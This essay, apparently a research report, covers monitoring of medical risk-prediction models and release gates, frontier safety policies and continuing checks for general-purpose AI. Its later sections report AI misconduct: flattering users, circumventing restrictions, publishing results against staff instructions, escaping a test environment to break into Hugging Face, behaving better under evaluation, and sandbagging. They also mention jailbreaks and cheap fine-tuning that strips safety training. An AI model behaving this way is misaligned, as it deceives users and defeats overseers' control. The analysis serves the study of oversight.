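A hospital could check a risk prediction model only on untreated patients. This takes little effort, but those patients are mostly the ones with low predicted risk. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the hospital has no untreated patients on whom to check its alerts. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) warns that this approach can raise too many false alarms, and examines how doctors' excessive trust in a model may delay detection of a real decline in its performance.

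The most direct remedy is to withhold a small share of alerts at random. In the example, withholding 5% would affect five flagged patients out of every 1,000 patients. A hospital with 1,000 patients a month would collect 60 such cases in a year, enough to measure a precision of about 80% to within 10 percentage points. If treatment prevents 40% of events, about 19 of those 60 patients would have an event that an alert could have prevented. That harm is hard to justify once doctors rely on the alerts, but more acceptable when a model is new and nobody knows whether it helps.

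Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, propose estimating the prevented events and adding them back:

true precision = apparent precision + events prevented by alerts / patients flagged

Suppose doctors treated 50 of every 1,000 patients before the alerts and 150 afterwards, and each treatment prevents 0.4 events on average. The alerts then prevent (150 − 50) × 0.4 = 40 events per 1,000 patients, so the true precision is 60% + 40/100 = 100%.

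In simulations, this method recovered the true figures even when the apparent precision was off by about 65%. However, it depends heavily on knowing how well the treatment works. If each treatment prevents 0.2 events, the alerts prevent only 20 events and the true precision is 80%, so a hospital that assumed 0.4 would miss a serious decline. The method also works only for models that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and influence doctors only through alerts. Epic's model would not qualify because it produces a new score every 15 minutes.

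Ansari and colleagues also consider two simpler remedies. A hospital could track patients' health directly, but deaths may fall because of the season or a new drug, and good alerts may not reduce deaths if doctors ignore them. Developers could also give the model information about treatment. But sicker patients get more treatment, so the model may learn to associate treatment with danger and overestimate the risk for patients whom the treatment protects.

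Until a better method exists, a hospital could combine checks that treatment does not distort. It could count missing inputs and track how often unflagged patients have an event, a rate that stays the same in the table above. Neither check would detect that the model had started flagging many healthy people, so someone would still have to review a sample of alerts by hand.

### How much monitoring takes place

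Many hospitals do not test the models they use. Nong and colleagues found in *Health Affairs* that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested it for bias. These figures probably overstate how many hospitals keep checking their models, because a hospital that tested a model once before buying it could answer yes. Interviews reported in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* suggest that it is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring.

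*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* reports that one study found only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models had plans for surveillance after deployment.

Recalls show some of what goes wrong with medical AI devices. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to FDA recall records up to November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times, most commonly because of a diagnostic or measurement error. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. This suggests that many of the faults were present at release, which supports stronger testing beforehand.

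The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among 903 devices. Manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But after adjustment for other differences between the devices, the estimated one-year recall risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the estimates were uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

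Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers recalled half of the 16 devices that appeared in both US adverse-event reports and European safety notices, compared with 2.7% of those that appeared in neither. This association looks useful for surveillance, but some of the notices may have concerned the same problem as the recall, in which case they gave no early warning.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of cleared AI devices had reported adverse events, a lower rate than for comparable devices without AI. The AI devices may be safer, or adverse-event reporting may miss more of their failures. Such reporting detects a broken pump more easily than a model that starts missing 15% of tumours instead of 10%, because each missed tumour looks like an ordinary mistake. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical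 devices* found that the FDA's reports on AI devices were often vague or inaccurate and left out whether the training data represented the patients.

A registry that pools cases from many hospitals could detect such changes. The American College of Radiology runs one, Assess-AI, which compares the output of imaging software with radiologists' reports. A rise in disagreement would be a useful warning. Agreement is weaker evidence that the software is correct, since a radiologist who has seen its answer may repeat its mistake.

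In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use and what should trigger further evaluation. The request created no new duties for manufacturers.

### Whether patients fare better

Good evidence shows that monitoring finds problems in medical models and that updates often correct their predictions. There is almost no evidence that patients live longer or suffer less as a result. The Perth studies measured errors in bed forecasts, Davis and colleagues measured predictions, and Wong and colleagues did not study deaths. Evidence of patient outcomes is also missing for most of the devices themselves, as the title *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* indicates.

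Better predictions do not necessarily help patients. A more accurate sepsis score does not improve their outcomes if doctors have already spotted the infection or have no effective treatment. In the Michigan study, the original model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all sepsis cases. *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction* (2020) recommends randomised trials that compare patients' outcomes and count the alerts staff had to handle.

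To find out whether continuous verification helps, researchers would have to give every hospital the same model and vary only how it is maintained, because a trial of alerts against no alerts would show only whether the model helps. Half the hospitals, chosen at random, would keep a fixed version. The others would monitor calibration and missing data, with written triggers for updating the model or switching it off. The trial would compare deaths between the two groups, so its result would not depend on the model's apparent precision, which treatment distorts.

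About 10% of the sepsis patients in Wong and colleagues' study died in hospital. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 10% to 9%, the trial would need about 13,500 sepsis patients in each group, and more because patients within a hospital are similar. If only some of the fixed models drifted, the average benefit might be half a percentage point, and detecting it would take about 55,000 patients in each group. The trial would also have to last several years, since a fixed model may perform well at first.

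The trial would be dauntingly large but feasible, because hundreds of hospitals already use the second version of Epic's model. It would also be easier to justify than withholding alerts from individual patients. Hospitals in the fixed group would provide the same care as many hospitals do now, and an independent committee could stop the trial if their patients fared clearly worse.

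## General-purpose AI models: release tests and continuing checks

Companies concentrate many of their safety tests for general-purpose AI models just before public release. That date matters commercially, but it is a poor boundary between testing and use because the developer has usually started using the model before any customer can. The model's purpose is also less defined than that of a hospital's sepsis model, since it may write software, give personal advice or operate a computer.

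### Use before the release and change after it

Before releasing a new model, developers use it themselves to write code and run experiments. Inside the company, the model may have access to systems that customers' copies can't reach, including the software that trains and tests its successors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, treats AI companies as the most likely near-term setting for serious sabotage by an AI system. A gate at public release would come too late to prevent sabotage during this internal use.

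A system can change after the tests even if its developer leaves the model alone. The developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. A customer can give the model tools, such as access to email, or fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, could undo the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safety training somewhat.

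People also keep finding ways to get better results from the same model, so OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats any one-time test of what a model can do as a lower bound. This is a problem for safety arguments that rely on a model being unable to do something. If testers find that a model cannot carry out a cyberattack, someone may later write software that helps it do so, and the finding will no longer hold even though the model hasn't changed.

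Testing before release matters much more when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then run a copy, and nobody can monitor or withdraw all the copies. Continuing checks might still reveal a danger, but the developer could do little about it.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed the company's review.

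OpenAI had combined several changes, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. OpenAI released it although some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off.

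OpenAI's published specification already discouraged sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, pointed out to Fortune (2025). But the release process had no test for it.

A larger trial would probably not have helped, because the trial measured approval and flattery earns approval. Trial size matters more for detecting rare harms. Suppose an update leads one user in 100,000 to do something dangerous each week. A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have a 90% chance of containing no such case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so the update would lead to about 5,000 cases a week.

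OpenAI finished rolling out the update on a Friday and noticed a problem by Sunday. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Afterwards it added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unhealthy personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the user metrics look good.

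Monitoring revealed a gap in the release tests, and the new tests should catch the next sycophantic update before release. The problem was fixed quickly because it was obvious in ordinary conversation and the old version was still available. If a model gave slightly worse medical advice, the change might go unnoticed for months. Restoring the old version also could not undo what people had already done with the model's encouragement.

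### Failures inside the company

In 2026 OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not caught. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one sometimes kept looking for a way around it. A sequence of actions could be unacceptable even if each step looked acceptable on its own.

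OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. When engineers replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access. The replay is good evidence that OpenAI fixed known problems, but much weaker evidence that the safeguards would catch unfamiliar ones.

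Limiting access to the model did not contain all of its effects. The model once published a research result on a public website after staff had told it to report only inside the company. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other researchers had already seen the idea and used it. The disclosure was harmless and arguably helped them, but dangerous information would have been just as hard to take back.

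Testing a model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). A rule against releasing a model before its tests are complete would not have prevented this. The tests themselves should have required approval before they began, based on evidence that the environment could contain the agents.

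OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In mid-August, its largest planned run of that type was still on hold. Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now requires monitoring for all training of that type and for evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

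Under its new procedure, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Advocates of continuous verification want this sort of default, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue.

An hour may still be too long. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. For the fastest harms, software would have to stop the system automatically and let people decide later whether to restart it.

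Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed OpenAI's decision to pause the long-running model and describe its failures. But he rejects monitoring as a medium- or long-term solution if models keep trying to get around their restrictions and get better at it. This objection is strong against a company that relies on catching bad behaviour without reducing it. OpenAI says it is also changing how it trains its models, so how often they attempt violations would measure progress better than the share of attempts it catches.

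### What brings a model back for testing

The largest developers combine a release gate with later checks, but they differ in what triggers a new check. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, starts from the first external release of a new model. OpenAI still treats its Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its rules, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal duties.

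| Rules | Assessment tied to a release | What prompts another look | Duty tied to the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published analysis when a public model is significantly more capable than those already analysed | An internal model that poses significantly greater risks, with an analysis due within 30 days of that finding | A Risk Report every three to six months |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Tests before external release of every frontier model | New conditions of use that make the old reports inapplicable, or an update with an unexpectedly large gain in capability | No fixed interval for retesting a model |
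| OpenAI, legal duties | Risk assessment before deployment | Strong grounds to doubt the reasons for accepting a model's risks, such as a serious incident | A decision every six months on whether to update reports for the most capable models |
| Google | Full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, with an exception for some low-risk trials | New capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk | Review of the framework at least once a year |

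Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an update needs the full process if it turns out to be unexpectedly capable, but someone has to test the update to find that out. Google addresses this with a lighter check after each round of further training. The check compares the new version with the last one that had a full assessment, so a series of small gains should eventually trigger another full assessment. Comparing each version only with the previous update could miss these gradual gains, just as a medical product can decline through updates that each seem acceptable.

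Anthropic's reporting schedule helps with the same problem, because each Risk Report covers all the company's public models, even if no single release was a big step. The company also publishes a system card with new models. But a Risk Report may describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that date might not appear in one for about seven months.

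The release tests and triggers focus mainly on capability. The GPT-4o update would have passed most of them, because it made the model more sycophantic without making it much better at anything dangerous. OpenAI's promise to block launches over behaviour covers that case, but a developer that retests only when a model becomes more capable could miss one that had become less honest.

Companies also decide for themselves whether their models have crossed a threshold. When a Google model reaches an alert threshold, the company may raise the threshold if it judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is still far from having the dangerous capability. This may be sensible if the first threshold was badly chosen, but a company could also use it to avoid ever failing its own test.

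On 7 August 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the company's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI kept much of the work on Astra paused but let some training and tests continue under stricter security rules. This complied with the framework only if those rules were adequate safeguards, and OpenAI made that judgement itself.

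Testing rules also change. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months (Anthropic, 2026). In 2024, after finishing one round three days late, the company lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. In February 2026, it reported that ruling out one dangerous level of capability had become increasingly difficult and subjective. It therefore published a separate report on the risk of sabotage by its stronger models, rather than rely on the finding that they were below that level.

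Later that month Anthropic rewrote the policy. It separated what it would do alone from what it thought the industry should do, arguing that a company that paused alone might fall behind less careful ones. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the new safety goals are not hard commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. Between February and July 2026 the company issued five versions. Some changes made the policy stricter, such as letting an oversight body request outside reviews. But a voluntary threshold that a company can revise gives outsiders little assurance about what will happen when a valuable model crosses it.

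### Legal duties in Europe and California

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs it must assess a covered model's most serious risks before putting the model on the market, and then keep its report to the authorities current. According to OpenAI, the company must update the report if it has good reason to think that its reasons for accepting the model's risks no longer hold.

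Every six months OpenAI must also consider an update for its most capable models. It may decide against one if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the code. The exception for a planned release saves paperwork, but people may keep using the old model long after the new one appears. OpenAI's written justification for a model must include foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. This is close to a re-evaluation trigger, but a full trigger would also specify what happens to the model until it is re-evaluated.

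California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, usually every three months.

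That last duty exists because a model can be dangerous before release. However, neither the code nor SB 53 requires a government to approve a model first. Under both, the developer assesses the model and decides whether to release it.

### The American move towards a gate

The US federal government moved closer to gating model releases in June 2026. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which officials could access the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

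Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The withdrawal lasted 19 days, so a government can evidently act against a model that already has customers. It is less clear what evidence a developer needs. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that officials would not disclose details of the framework. A secret standard may be harder to game, but developers cannot check their models against it, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply it consistently.

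Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more explicit system in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he would have a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

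The waiting period adds a gate before an important internal use, which a public release gate does not cover. It would give evaluators time to study a model before its work became part of its successor. Deciding what counts as a "much stronger" model is difficult, and a developer that decides for itself has a reason to describe each improvement as small.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by adding costs that only established companies can bear. Amodei's company would have an interest in how the rules were written. That is a good reason to keep the thresholds high enough to spare small developers and to stop the leading companies from choosing their own evaluators, but it doesn't show that outside testing is unnecessary. The heads of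 several competing companies had backed Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, which could reflect either a shared worry or a shared interest.

### A safety case with no expiry date

Government evaluators would need something definite to evaluate. Google DeepMind published an unusually clear example, a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming. The company argued that a model would need both exceptional stealth and an understanding of its own situation to do so, and that Gemini fell short in tests of these abilities.

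*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found the tests moderately convincing about the tasks they covered but only weakly convincing about real use. Two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the safety case. The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though no concealment was involved. It came through a trusted channel, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

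The reviewers wanted the safety case to state both its validity boundaries and how long it would remain valid. Developers want their models to understand their circumstances better, because that makes them more useful, and the same improvement would undermine a claim that a model lacks situational awareness. The safety case could therefore be expected to expire, but its writers hadn't said what observation would show that it had. The reviewers would have it re-evaluated after events such as model updates, jumps in capability and wider deployment.

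They also noted that results for one version don't guarantee the same results for the next unless developers control the changes and repeat the tests. An internal model that writes code for the test system might also alter the evidence about itself or its successors, so checking the model includes checking who can change the tests.

Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case. They had little contact with the company, and it was unclear whether it had used the safety case to decide on deployment. A bigger team with good access could work faster. When Anthropic uses external reviewers, it asks for their comments within 30 days. But if developers release new versions faster than anyone can review them, a gate will either slow releases or let models through on arguments that nobody has examined properly.

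### Whether safeguards get stronger

Some safeguards have improved considerably. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Such a jailbreak gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden questions. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to defeat the earlier model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to defeat the later model's. They still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

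Needing seven hours to find a jailbreak is a useful obstacle to a casual user, but only one attacker has to do the work. If the jailbreak works for a month and 1,000 people copy it, the effort averages under half a minute per person. The time a developer takes to notice and block a jailbreak therefore matters as much as the time needed to find it. The comparison is also between two different models, each tested with the methods known at the time. To find out how well a system's protection lasts, the institute would have to attack that same system again every few months with newer methods.

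Newer versions are not safer in every respect. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They asked each version 100 sensitive questions that it should have declined. GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June. GPT-3.5 answered 2 in March and 8 in June, although chance could explain an increase that small. With a known jailbreak added, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% to 31%, while GPT-3.5's fell only from 100% to 96%.

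An operator who switched versions could therefore gain a lot of protection, or almost none, without the product's name changing. The study is old and covers only two models, but the test takes few resources to run. A hospital or bank that builds on someone else's model could keep its own fixed set of questions and run it whenever the supplier announces an update, and between announcements in case an update goes unannounced.

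### Models that recognise a test

Repeating a test is less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation. When the researchers altered that reasoning to make a model more aware of the test, it took fewer covert actions. A model can therefore behave better in tests than in use, even without a deliberate plan to deceive.

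A model might also perform badly on purpose to hide a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. Under its framework, OpenAI looks for ways to draw out the hidden ability or, if that fails, assumes a cautious upper limit for it. The DeepMind reviewers found no such precaution in the Gemini safety case. They add that a test of behaviour cannot distinguish a model that lacks an ability from one that is hiding it.

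This gives monitoring in real use an advantage, because the tasks are real. But a model that can recognise a test may also learn to recognise a monitor, or misbehave only when it detects no monitoring. Developers are trying to read models' internal activity, which would make such concealment harder. OpenAI's new monitoring already includes detectors that do this.

### When a first failure could be catastrophic

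Continuing checks improve by learning from failures, so they are enough only if people can survive and repair the first failure of each kind. This has been true so far of the sycophantic update, the long-running model and the Hugging Face break-in, each of which surprised its developer. By the formula that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, three survivable failures out of three would justify only 80% confidence that the next will be survivable. Even that may be too high, since the next failure will probably involve a more capable model.

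The most useful evidence would show whether mild misbehaviour gives warning of severe misbehaviour. For each new type of misbehaviour, companies could publish the earliest example they can find in their logs, how serious it was, and how it was first detected. If mild examples reliably came before severe ones over several generations of models, careful monitoring of limited use would have a good chance of working. If some types were already severe when they first appeared in a new model, its developer would have no mild examples to learn from.

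Developers could also check their release tests by using them to predict how often each kind of violation will occur, then comparing the predictions with monitored use, as carmakers could do with their simulators. If the predictions were accurate for a few generations of models, that would be a strong reason to trust the tests, provided the models had not also learned to behave well when monitored. OpenAI's tests in 2026 would have done badly on this check because they missed entire kinds of failure.

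The response needs testing as well. Independent engineers could train a model to attempt a specific forbidden act, place it in a sealed copy of the company's systems, and record whether the staff and software stopped it before the last step. If they stopped all of 300 varied attempts, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 1%. That might be good enough for an attack that damages one website, but it is far too high for one that could kill thousands of people. For systems that could cause that much harm, the DeepMind reviewers cite a standard of around a one-in-a-billion probability of failure. Drills cannot show that a system meets this standard, because that would take about three billion of them without a failure.

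For harms on that scale, the evidence would have to show that there are barriers that work even if the monitor fails, such as physically disconnecting the test computers from the internet. Engineers can inspect and attack such a barrier before the model arrives. Where no such barrier exists, the decision has to come before the model gets the access it would need to cause the harm, which may be long before its release.
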